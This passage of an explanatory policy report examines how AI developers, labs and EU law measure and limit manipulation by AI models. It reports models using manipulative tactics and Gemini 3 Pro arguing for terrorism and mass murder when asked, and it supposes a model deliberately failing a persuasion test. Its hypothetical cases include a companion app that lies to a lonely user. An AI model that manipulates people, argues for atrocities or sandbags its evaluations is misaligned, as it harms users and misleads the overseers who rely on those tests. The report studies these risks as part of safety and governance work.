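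Suppose, for example, that 100 people talk to each model, and 10 switch sides after talking to the old one and 18 after talking to the new one. The odds have nearly doubled. But even if the models were equally persuasive, a gap of at least this size would appear by chance more than one time in ten, so most researchers would not call it significant. The critics are right that a null result from a small study doesn't show that two models are equal, but their own reading is also only a best guess. For a safety decision, it is more useful to know whether even the top of the margin of error is below the alert threshold, and checking that requires knowing the threshold.

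The test is also broader than the CCL, which concerns manipulative ability. An experiment of this kind counts every change of mind, including those that honest arguments produce. Akbulut and colleagues call their version of the measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. A model could set off the alert just by being extremely good at explaining things truthfully.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

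Google tests separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics, which it calls propensity, and how often people change their beliefs or behaviour, which it calls efficacy. These correspond to process harm and outcome harm. The CCL is about misuse, and a person misusing a model can instruct it to manipulate, so the risk depends on whether the manipulation works. Google therefore relies mainly on efficacy to decide whether a model is near the CCL. Propensity matters more to ordinary users, who may encounter manipulation they didn't ask for.

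Propensity is much easier to measure. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google had a chatbot play a person making a decision while the model talked to it, then counted the model's manipulative tactics automatically. Gemini 3 Pro used these tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when its instructions supplied manipulative techniques and when it was told only to help the user decide.

In policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, more manipulative tactics did not mean more persuasion. This is evidence against an option they considered, which was for developers to count tactics instead of running slow experiments on people. Simulated users are also an imperfect substitute for people. The model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones, probably because the two behave differently in conversation.

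### Money, politics and health

The Gemini 3 Pro report covered participants in one country, and its petitions and donations suited political causes. The nine studies that Akbulut and colleagues published in March 2026 were much broader, with 3,590 participants in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a local equivalent) between a steady fund and a risky one. The model then argued for one of the funds in a conversation of at least five exchanges. Afterward, participants divided the money again and believed they could stake a real bonus of about a dollar on their choice. In the health studies, participants compared two invented food supplements, one stronger but with more side effects, and could give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The policy studies again used petitions and donations.

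The model had the most influence on investments, less on policy and the least on health. In finance, it did better than the cards at strengthening people's views, reversing them and getting people to stake their bonus. In health, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a summary of the work for Google DeepMind, that success in one domain did not predict success in another.

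The design of the studies may explain part of this. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in caution about health made it stick closely to its instructions, and participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that subject. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups, and this made the chatbot look weaker by comparison. So the ranking doesn't establish that people are harder to manipulate about their health. It does show that one overall score for manipulation would be misleading, and that we can infer little about investment advice from a reassuring result on political opinions.

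Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while 9 of 14 comparisons between Britain and the United States showed no significant difference. On policy and health, participants in India were more likely to commit themselves to an action, such as signing a petition or paying for a trial, even though fewer of them had become surer of their views. A threshold based on opinion ratings alone could miss such effects on behaviour. But these comparisons pool the experimental conditions, so the differences may partly reflect how readily people in each country sign or donate, regardless of what they have just read.

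Whether a model reaches the CCL therefore depends heavily on which contexts count as high-stakes. If influence doesn't carry over from one subject or country to another, Google can rule out the CCL only for the contexts it has tested.

### Persuasion on extreme topics

FAR.AI instead studies whether a model will argue for something terrible. Its Attempt-to-Persuade Eval instructs a model to convince a user of a given claim, supplies the user's opening objection, and records whether the model tries. The claims range from harmless ones about desserts to ones about terrorism and child abuse. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, FAR.AI's account of the first tests in August 2025, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro produced empathic and coercive arguments for joining ISIS. Many of the models that made such arguments would have refused a direct request for help with the same crime.

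By February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had largely stopped their models from arguing for clearly harmful claims. Kowal and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did so. Gemini 3 Pro argued for such claims about 90% of the time without a jailbreak, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on subjects that included mass murder, torture and human trafficking. When the researchers removed lines describing the exercise as research and urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time. Setting the model to reason at greater length reduced the rate to about 25%.

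How can a model argue for mass murder on request and still be well below Google's threshold for manipulation? The tests measure different things:

| What the test measures | How | Result for Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to argue for extreme claims | FAR.AI instructs the model to persuade and records whether it tries | It tried about 90% of the time with little reasoning, and about 25% with more |
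| Use of manipulative tactics | Google DeepMind counts them in the model's replies | More frequent than in Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Effect on people | Google DeepMind compares people who used the chatbot with people who read cards | Greater than the cards on most measures, but below the alert threshold |

A model that complies with a request to argue for a massacre may still be bad at convincing anyone, in which case it would not reach the CCL. The CCL also describes what a model could do without safeguards, and refusal is a safeguard, so a highly skilled manipulator would reach it even if it refused every improper request. FAR.AI's result is therefore evidence that Gemini 3 Pro's safeguards against harmful persuasion were poor, and that two competitors had shown how much better they could be, but not that Google misjudged whether the model had reached the CCL. King notes that Google DeepMind's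 manipulation research doesn't cover safeguards on subjects such as terrorism and child safety, which Google tests separately.

The low overall rate of openly harmful replies that Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro could be consistent with FAR.AI's results, although it looks harder to reconcile with them. Outside testers sent the model about 75,000 prompts on subjects including radicalisation and threats to democracy. An average over so many prompts can be low even if the model fails badly on one type of request, and FAR.AI found that developers had overlooked one such type, instructions to persuade somebody else.

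Nobody knows how well Gemini 3 Pro's arguments for terrorism would work, because testing them on people would be unethical. Kowal and colleagues argue that the arguments could do serious damage even if they rarely succeeded. Even if such a test were allowed, an experiment with 610 participants would probably miss an effect on one person in 10,000.

Google has since expanded its assessment of manipulation. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, devotes about fifteen pages to it, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro, and includes separate parts on threat models, bringing out the model's full ability, and independent testing. The report also has a chapter on safeguards against misuse, with tests of how well they cover dangerous requests and resist attempts to bypass them. That chapter has headings for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons but none for manipulation.

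### Which other developers track manipulation

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now assesses manipulation too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation beside CBRN weapons and cyberattacks as one of three capabilities that the company evaluates under its own safety framework. OpenAI has counted manipulation as a systemic risk since May 2026, though without tiers of capability.

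Other companies address the subject outside their lists of severe risks. Akbulut and colleagues cite Meta's model card for Llama 3, a 2024 study by Anthropic of how persuasive its models were, and OpenAI's Model Spec as referring to manipulation or something close to it. None of these documents commits the company to holding back a model that reaches a given level of persuasive ability.

This also matters for Google's approach, because Google expects its recommended security levels to be effective only if all frontier developers apply them. For manipulation, the developers would first have to agree on what ability should trigger those levels.

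## Limits proposed by researchers in Shanghai and Berkeley

Google has not published the test result that would trigger its manipulation alert. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets the warning line for the lab's own tests at a success rate of 60%. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a limit in the same year that describes harmful results in words and gives no score.

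### The yellow line

The lab sorts models into three zones. Developers can release a green model as usual while they monitor it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and a red one calls for a halt to development or release. The yellow line, where the yellow zone begins, is an early warning, much like Google's alert thresholds. The red line marks what the lab considers intolerable.

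To test persuasion, the lab recruited 8,913 people to discuss nine topics with ten models. Participants rated their agreement with a proposal from 1 to 10, talked with a model for more than five turns, and then rated the proposal again. The model posed as a helpful assistant but had instructions to push their opinions in a particular direction.

Any movement in that direction counts as a success, so a move from 3 to 4 counts as much as one from 3 to 10. The lab's safety score is 1 minus the success rate, so the yellow line of 60% is a safety score of 0.4.

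The lab says only that it based the 60% line for persuasion on its own results and considers it a practical early warning. It did not tie the line to the success rate of a trained canvasser, a television advertisement or anything else outside the experiment. By contrast, it derived its line for troubleshooting biological experiments from the performance of human experts, so crossing that line has a clear meaning. The models' success rates at persuading people ranged from 41.1% to 63.1%, and only Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet crossed the 60% line.

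### People and models as subjects

The lab also ran the test with OpenAI's o4-mini playing a voter in place of the human participants. Other models tried to reverse its opinion and succeeded 76% of the time on average, compared with 51% when the participants were human. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate was 63.1% with people and 93.7% with the AI voter. The lab concluded that AI voters are easier to persuade and cannot directly stand in for humans.

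Yet the lab's summary places most models in the yellow zone because of their "effective influence on humans". Only one model crossed the line with human subjects, so the claim about most models depends on the tests with the AI voter.

A further test asked the AI voter simply to vote for or against a ballot proposal. Here the lab assumed a baseline success rate of 50% and adjusted the safety score accordingly:

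$$\text{safety score} = \frac{1 - \text{success rate}}{1 - 0.5}$$

On this scale, a score of 0.4 corresponds to a success rate of 80%. The lab nevertheless applied the 60% line to its experiments with AI voters. Of the 23 model versions it tested on ballot proposals, 20 exceeded 60%, but only nine exceeded 80%.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the lab's results with tests of ten newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Success rates in the attitude-reversal test now ranged from 82.2% to 98.8%, but the models were again trying to persuade an AI voter. The update only summarised the earlier experiment with people.

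| Who was persuaded | Task | Range of success rates | Models above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2025 | Rate a proposal from 1 to 10 | 41.1% to 63.1% | 1 of 10 |
| AI voter, 2025 | Rate a proposal from 1 to 10 | 49.1% to 93.7% | 8 of 10 |
| AI voter, 2025 | Vote for or against | 56.8% to 97.2% | 20 of 23 |
| AI voter, 2026 | Rate a proposal from 1 to 10 | 82.2% to 98.8% | 10 of 10 |
| AI voter, 2026 | Vote for or against | 65.3% to 94.4% | 10 of 10 |

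The new figures are easy to misread. A web summary, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, reports success rates of "80–98%", omits that they come from the AI voter, and concludes that AI could influence opinion on a large scale. Results from an AI voter are poor evidence for that, because people were much harder to persuade in 2025.

These results are better evidence of a risk to AI agents than to people. If a company's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's chatbot, the chatbot might talk it into a bad contract. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues propose training models on records of how people resist persuasion. This training reduced the average change of opinion in two of Alibaba's Qwen models by 62% and 49%. It makes AI agents harder to manipulate but does not protect people.

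### Why these tests can't find a red line

The lab describes its red line as "unacceptable, severe, or autonomous mass manipulation" and sets no numerical threshold for it. It acknowledges that its tests cannot fully assess this line because they consist of single, short sessions. It recommends longer studies with many agents in real-world settings, and adds that its measure of opinion change doesn't capture long-term manipulation.

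Suppose a companion chatbot talks to a lonely man every evening for six months. In the first month it mostly listens. By the third it has begun to criticise his friends, and by the sixth it is urging him to give his savings to a political movement. Any one of these conversations might barely change his opinion of the movement. If the chatbot does this to a million people, the result could be mass manipulation that a test of one conversation could easily miss.

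This also limits what one can infer from the lab's main finding that no model crossed a red line. The lab saw no crossing in its persuasion tests, but those tests could not rule one out.

### What a success rate leaves out

A chatbot could talk to 100 people about whether their town's buses should be blue and move 70 of them from 5 to 6 on the ten-point scale. Another could talk to 100 people with diabetes about whether they should stop taking insulin and move 70 of them from 2 to 8. Both would have a success rate of 70%, which puts them in the yellow zone. But if one in ten of the people who moved acted on the new opinion, the second chatbot would have led seven people to stop a treatment that may be keeping them alive.

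Now suppose the insulin chatbot were less persuasive and moved only 30 people from 2 to 8. By the same reasoning, three people would stop their treatment. But the success rate would be 30%, which would put the chatbot in the green zone and rank it as safer than the chatbot that talks about buses.

The lab also reports the average change of opinion, which addresses part of this problem. In the 2026 attitude-reversal test, GPT-5.2 and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 had almost the same success rate (82.6% and 82.2%), but their average changes were 2.69 and 3.64 points. Qwen3-Max succeeded more often than ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B (95.5% against 90.7%) but moved the voter less on average (3.25 points against 4.37).

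An average change still doesn't show what the conversation was about, and, like Google's test, it doesn't separate manipulation from honest persuasion. A chatbot that convinced 70 people to resume taking their insulin by telling them the truth would also fall in the yellow zone.

### The Berkeley threshold

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including persuasion and manipulation. Its definition of intolerable risk includes severe harm to human rights and unwelcome changes to a society's values. Unlike OpenAI's definition, it could therefore cover an election stolen without bloodshed.

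Their reason for including persuasion is that targeted propaganda can undermine democracy, social cohesion and people's autonomy. They give the example of covert, personalised conversations that recruit people into extremist movements. As evidence they cite studies of personalised persuasion, an experiment in which AI-written messages changed Americans' views on policy, and OpenAI's finding that o3-mini's arguments were about as persuasive as human ones. They then recommend two thresholds:

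1. AI-assisted attacks "outpace status quo techniques" for obtaining sensitive information or cloning identities, leading to successful fraud.
2. A model's output contains misinformation that causes immediate severe harm, which faster spread could make worse.

These thresholds fit the reasons badly. A chatbot could draw a teenager into an extremist group by dwelling on real grievances, without committing fraud or saying anything false. The second threshold isn't about skill at persuasion, since Raman and colleagues' case study of it concerns falsehoods that spread without any intent to deceive, such as claims that a model has made up. They say that their thresholds cover only some of the risks in each category, but here they leave out radicalisation, which they used to justify the category.

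### "Good, not perfect"

Raman and colleagues argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds, because data are scarce and the harm could happen before better data arrive. When in doubt, they would rather set the limit too low than too high. They recommend placing it where AI causes a "substantial" increase in risk, to leave a margin before the increase becomes severe. A substantial increase has to be more than detectable, since a large enough experiment can detect an effect too small to matter.

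They also suggest that developers could compare the top of the margin of error with the limit, as well as the average. Suppose the limit is 60%, and 58% of 900 people in an experiment change their minds. The model passes on the average, but the margin of error is about 3 points, so the true rate could be 61%. Raman and colleagues would want a larger experiment before anyone relied on the result.

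Crossing a threshold doesn't always have to stop a model's development. For misinformation, the researchers would rather keep an unreliable model out of sensitive uses such as healthcare.

### Would current models cross it?

Raman and colleagues describe the damage from AI misinformation as "arguably" not yet intolerable, but report that many experts already consider the persuasive effects of frontier models unacceptable. They write that the risk may already be intolerable if judged by capability and consequences alone. But they also note that it is hard to prove that AI caused a particular harm, and that journalists and fact-checkers still provide some protection.

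Whether current models cross the fraud threshold depends on what "outpace" means. AI can imitate a relative's voice on the phone far more cheaply than a human impersonator can. If being faster and cheaper than older methods is enough, current models probably cross the threshold. If AI fraud must also succeed more often or take more money, someone would have to measure that before judging whether they cross it.

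Whether a model crosses the misinformation threshold depends on how people use it, so it is hard to say that a model as such has crossed it. A false claim about a vaccine is harmless in a tool for writing novels, but could kill people if a popular health chatbot repeats it during a pandemic. The wording also refers to harm that the output is causing, so a developer could be certain that a model had crossed the threshold only after people had been hurt. That conflicts with Raman and colleagues' aim of preventing harm. They suggest making thresholds more precise with figures for how far misinformation spreads and how many people engage with it, but leave the figures as "x%" and "y%".

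### The case for and against a pass mark

A numerical limit such as the Shanghai lab's 60% avoids this vagueness. A developer that has committed to it can't see a result of 63% and then decide that 65% is a more sensible limit. Outsiders can also check results against the limit and see, for example, that Claude 4 Sonnet exceeded it by 3.1 points with human subjects. Because the lab gave models from several companies the same test, readers can compare them.

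The lab also judges other companies' products, which removes one conflict of interest. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk.

But a single limit can quickly stop being useful. By February 2026, all ten of the newer models exceeded 60% with the AI voter, so the 60% limit no longer separated them. Raising it to 90% would separate them again, but would also accept some models that the old limit would have flagged, which is another form of risk creep. The 60% limit may still be informative in tests with human subjects, but the lab has not published such a test of the newer models.

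Even a higher limit would give inconsistent results. Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest success rate in the 2026 attitude-reversal test but the highest in the voting test, at 94.4%. MiniMax-M2.1 scored 95.3% on attitude reversal and 68.0% on voting. With a limit of 90%, each model would pass one test and fail the other.

A model might also deliberately fail to persuade. Raman and colleagues discuss this problem when they propose another 60% line, for a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Guessing would be right half the time, so they take 60% to indicate some real ability. But they warn that a model could stay below the line by deliberately answering at random. A model that recognised a persuasion test could similarly argue badly until the test was over.

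Another approach bases the limit on who is being influenced and what is at stake. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) calls red lines on large-scale manipulation a critical priority. It emphasises manipulation that targets large populations, decision-makers in high-stakes situations and children. Participants in the discussions did not all agree on its recommendations. Under such a limit, the insulin chatbot would count as much more serious than the one that talks about buses. The limit would still need a test that developers could run before release.

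A pass mark is probably most useful for deciding which models need closer study. For models near or above its yellow line, the Shanghai lab similarly recommends measures including targeted safety reviews and restrictions on particular uses. If a harmless model crosses the line, it gets an unnecessary review. It is more dangerous for a developer to treat a score below 60% as proof of safety and skip the review, because the model could still persuade 30 people in 100 to stop taking insulin.

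## Manipulation in European Union law

Unlike the limits proposed in Shanghai and Berkeley, the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is binding. Article 5 bans harmful manipulation and applies both to companies that supply AI systems and to organisations that use them. A company that breaks this ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also places duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in 2025 sets out how they can meet these duties for manipulation.

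### The conditions in Article 5

An AI system breaks the main manipulation ban, Article 5(1)(a), only if all of these conditions hold:

1. It uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to.
3. It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
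5. The result is significant harm to them or to someone else, or such harm is reasonably likely.

The AI Act's ban, as originally proposed, covered only subliminal techniques, such as images shown too briefly to notice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, European Parliament amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and the final text also covers unintended effects. Without these changes, the ban would not have covered most of the ways a chatbot can manipulate people.

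The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads each condition of the ban, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning. A manipulative technique typically exploits biases or psychological weaknesses, and a deceptive one presents false or misleading information. The ban covers hidden influence as well as techniques that people notice but can't resist. Despite the word "purposefully", it can also apply when nobody intended the manipulation, for example if a chatbot learns in training that guilt-tripping customers raises sales. A chatbot that sometimes makes things up is probably not deceptive in this sense if the company has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

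Material distortion means a substantial effect on behaviour. Authorities normally consider how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, but they can consider a particular person if the manipulation is personalised. They don't have to wait until someone has acted. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses to push them into hard exercise without rest or water. If some users could be expected to follow this advice and have heart attacks, and the company has taken no precautions, the chatbot breaks the ban even if the company meant well.

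The fourth condition compares a person's decision with the one they would have made without the technique. This counterfactual test is easier to meet than those in developers' frameworks. OpenAI's framework, for example, excludes harms that people could already cause at the same scale and cost with older tools, whereas the fourth condition can be met even if a human swindler could have achieved the same result.

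### How much harm is significant

The Act doesn't define significant harm, and unlike the state laws in California and New York, it sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. The European Commission focuses mainly on physical, psychological and financial harm. It recommends considering how severe the harm is, how many people it affects and how intensely, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. Bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't count as significant. Lasting or irreversible harm typically does, and brief, reversible harm may too if it happens often.

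Small harms to the same person can therefore add up. Suppose a chatbot tricks a man into paying €10 every evening. Each payment is trivial, but after a year he has lost €3,650. Now suppose it tricks 365 people into paying €10 once. The total loss is the same, but this probably doesn't qualify as significant harm, because the Commission writes that "individual effects should be always material and significant in each case". The Commission also counts the number of people affected, so a court might disagree. On the more natural reading, though, a large number of victims makes the harm worse only if it is already significant for each of them.

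There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. Authorities consider whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. If a user becomes depressed because of events in their life that the company couldn't have known about, the company is not responsible.

### Lawful persuasion

The Commission considers persuasion lawful when it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to weigh it up. It may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Ordinary lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself. Even subliminal techniques can be acceptable when users know about them and consent, for example in a language-learning app.

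A manipulative system can also be legal because it does little damage. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Quitting causes some stress and discomfort, but the health benefits outweigh them, so the ban doesn't apply. Honest advice that leads to serious harm is also outside the ban, because it involves no forbidden technique. Article 5(1)(a) therefore applies only where there is both process harm and actual or likely outcome harm.

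### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a particular social or economic position. It also applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. But nobody has to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the Commission assumes that people with these vulnerabilities are less able to protect themselves. One of the Commission's examples is a toy that gives a child digital rewards for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects. Harm that might be acceptable for most adults can be significant for a child.

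The list of groups is closed. It includes people in extreme poverty and may include migrants, people with unmanageable debts and the temporarily unemployed. It excludes lonely people because anyone can be lonely. A company that exploits loneliness may still break Article 5(1)(a), but only if its conduct meets all five conditions.

### The Code of Practice

The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks that arise from the models' capabilities. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do so. Signing the Code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Other developers have the same legal duties and must show compliance in some other way.

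The Code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control and CBRN weapons. It defines the risk as enabling a "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets can be large populations, such as a million voters, or individual decision-makers in high-stakes positions, such as a health minister. Damage to democratic processes or fundamental rights is enough, even if nobody is injured or loses money.

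For manipulation, as for the other three risks, signatories must:

- write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, and estimate how probable and how severe the harm would be;
- define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached;
- go ahead with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable with a safety margin, and otherwise restrict, withhold or withdraw it;
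- bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless they can't find any or the model is similar to one already judged safe;
- monitor the model after release and report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that covers manipulation. Meta refused to sign.

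OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework three months before the Code appeared. By signing the Code, it committed itself to assessing manipulation anyway, which probably explains why manipulation returned in its governance framework of May 2026. But that framework has no tiers for manipulation. The Code lets developers use other criteria where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four risks it lists, which include manipulation. OpenAI may have given the AI Office tiers that it hasn't published, since signatories must give the office an unredacted version of their framework. If it hasn't, its "exploratory" approach falls short of what it signed. Google has a tier for manipulation, its Critical Capability Level, but it is debatable whether that tier is measurable, because Google puts no numbers on "systematically and substantially".

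### A companion app and a voting guide

Suppose that Tom, who is 45 and lives alone, talks to a companion app every evening. The app repeatedly sends him false warnings that it will forget him unless he buys a €25 "memory pack" that day. Over a year he spends about €9,000 and falls behind on his rent.

A political party secretly runs a chatbot that calls itself a neutral voting guide. It talks to 3 million people and leaves out facts that would embarrass the party. On average their opinion of the party rises by 2 points out of 100, and 1% of them, or 30,000 people, change their vote.

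| Test | Companion app | Voting guide |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden technique | Yes, it lies about forgetting him | Yes, it lies about being neutral |
| Material distortion and impaired decision | Probably, as the lie drives him to pay again and again | Doubtful, as most people barely change their opinion |
| Decision not otherwise taken | Yes, if he would not have paid without the lie | Yes for 30,000 people, but nobody can identify them |
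| Significant harm | Probably, as he can't pay his rent | Doubtful, as no voter is injured or loses money |
| Article 5(1)(b) | Not for loneliness, but possibly once he is deep in debt | No, unless it exploits a listed group |
| Code of Practice | Only if the same thing happens to very many people | Yes |

Article 5(1)(a) was written for cases like Tom's. The European Commission gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and may drive some of them to suicide. An app that is merely appealing and keeps people talking is legal. If Tom had lost only €60, the ban would probably not apply, but EU consumer law might, because it has no threshold of significant harm. National criminal laws, such as France's offence of psychological subjection, may also apply in extreme cases.

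The Code hardly covers Tom's case, because it focuses on the manipulation of large populations and high-stakes decision-makers. If the app did the same to 2 million people, the developer of the underlying model would have good reason to treat it as a systemic risk, since Samwald and colleagues list public mental health as something to consider. But the Code applies to the model's developer, not to a separate company that makes the app, and it doesn't apply at all if the app runs on a small model.

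The results are reversed for the voting guide. A lawyer could still argue that the guide breaks Article 5, because the Commission counts effects on how people form opinions, names elections as a sensitive context and recommends considering indirect, systemic harm. But the Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, since they carry the highest fines. Denemark (2025) considers the notion of significant harm ambiguous in *Regulating the Unseen*, a study of how the Act applies to disinformation.

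The voting guide fits the Code's definition closely, but the consequences are weaker. The developer must assess in advance whether its model would make such a campaign much easier. The Code doesn't forbid the campaign, and nobody can use it to punish the party. If the party runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer may never find out. Separate EU rules on political advertising require advertisers to disclose their targeting methods and use of AI.

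### The red lines discussed at the Athens Roundtable

Neither route sets a level of persuasive power at which a model becomes illegal. Some of the 76 experts who discussed red lines at the Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025, wanted such a threshold. The Future Society reports a proposal to ban the release of any system that can shift beliefs, or create attachments such as romantic feelings, on a scale that threatens the autonomy of a large proportion of its users. Participants also discussed a strict ban on AI systems that encourage suicide, self-harm or violence. These ideas had notable support but not full consensus.

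The proposal on persuasion comes closer to covering process harm than Article 5 does, since it would not require anyone to lose money or fall ill. It could cover the companion app if many users became as attached as Tom. The voting guide's average shift of 2 points would probably be too small for the proposal to cover it. But participants identified secret loyalty, where a system covertly serves its provider or deployer instead of its users, as a key mark of unacceptable persuasion. The voting guide has this feature, however few people it persuades.

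Participants suggested controlled studies to find out whether a model had crossed such a line. The studies would compare people working alone, people helped by AI, and AI working alone. They could measure how much AI adds to a human persuader's ability, but someone would still have to decide how large an increase is too much.

### Proof, diffuse influence and free speech

Participants at the roundtable also doubted whether anyone could prove such cases. The Future Society reports that they found it hard to define "material" manipulation and to show that an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm, because effects differ between people and often appear late. Several feared that some harms will never be addressed if regulators wait for quantitative evidence.

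Article 5 reduces this problem by covering harm that is reasonably likely, and a company's own records may supply the evidence. Suppose the companion app's maker had tested its lie on a random half of 200,000 users. Those who saw it spent an average of €40 a month and the others spent €10, so the lie raised spending by an average of €30 a month. This wouldn't prove why Tom paid, but it would be strong evidence that the technique changes decisions. The accounts of the heaviest spenders would show whether serious losses were likely. Psychological harm that develops over months of private conversation is much harder to prove.

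Political influence raises a different difficulty because the harm may be large for a country but tiny for each voter. Article 5(1)(a) mentions harm to groups, but according to the Future of Privacy Forum, this was added to prevent discriminatory effects, so it is weak support for adding up millions of small shifts in opinion. The Code offers a stronger basis because it already deals with whole populations, but this leaves the EU with a duty to assess the risk and no clear ban on the act.

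A stricter law would conflict with freedom of expression, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. A truthful chatbot that openly campaigned for a party would be persuading people lawfully, even if it won over 30,000 voters. Article 5 holds up well against this objection because it targets techniques and harm, regardless of the opinion being promoted. The Code is more exposed because its definition includes persuasion as well as deception. If a developer based its tiers on how far a model moves opinions, as Google's and the Shanghai lab's experiments do, it might weaken the model's ability to make honest political arguments. Samwald and colleagues list freedom of expression among the things that AI can put at risk, so a developer has grounds for basing its tiers on deception and hidden influence instead.

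### Enforcement and amendments by the end of 2026

Article 5 has applied since February 2025, and national authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing it. Member states had to notify the Commission of their contact point for enforcement by August 2025, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, Gao (2026) reports in *EU AI Regulation Enters the Stage of "Substantive Enforcement"*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, gives the AI Office a larger role. The office will oversee certain systems built on general-purpose models or embedded in very large online platforms, according to the Commission press release *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*.

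The Commission's powers over the models themselves began on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

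Manipulation doesn't seem to have been the first priority. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. That month an advisory forum discussed AI companions as a possible area of work, and member states compared their experience with the bans. Uuk also describes an open letter in which researchers, campaign groups and members of the European Parliament call for the EU to be able to verify what developers report, because the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations.

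The Omnibus left the manipulation ban in place and added two others, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The wording quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) does not require proof that an image distorted anyone's behaviour or caused significant harm. Lawmakers could also ban chatbots that conceal which party they work for without requiring such proof, and that ban would cover the voting guide. Since August, companies have had to tell people when they are talking to an AI, but this doesn't reveal whose interests the AI serves.

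The next change for companion apps may come from consumer law. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would turn the existing directive on unfair commercial practices into a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty obligations, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The proposal includes bans on manipulative design and rules on addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of it but objects that it still leaves users too responsible for avoiding manipulation. Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, so an app that tricked Tom out of €60 would still come under the existing directive.

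## Experiments comparing AI with human persuaders

Google compared its models with flashcards, and OpenAI compared its models with comments by Reddit users. But without AI, a charity or political party that wanted to persuade people in conversation would hire skilled humans, so the difference AI makes depends partly on how it compares with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that made this comparison, in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. The team included researchers from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, and registered its plans for the experiments in advance.

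### AI against debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics, and the effects below are shifts relative to that group.

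The researchers tried hard to give the humans a fair chance:

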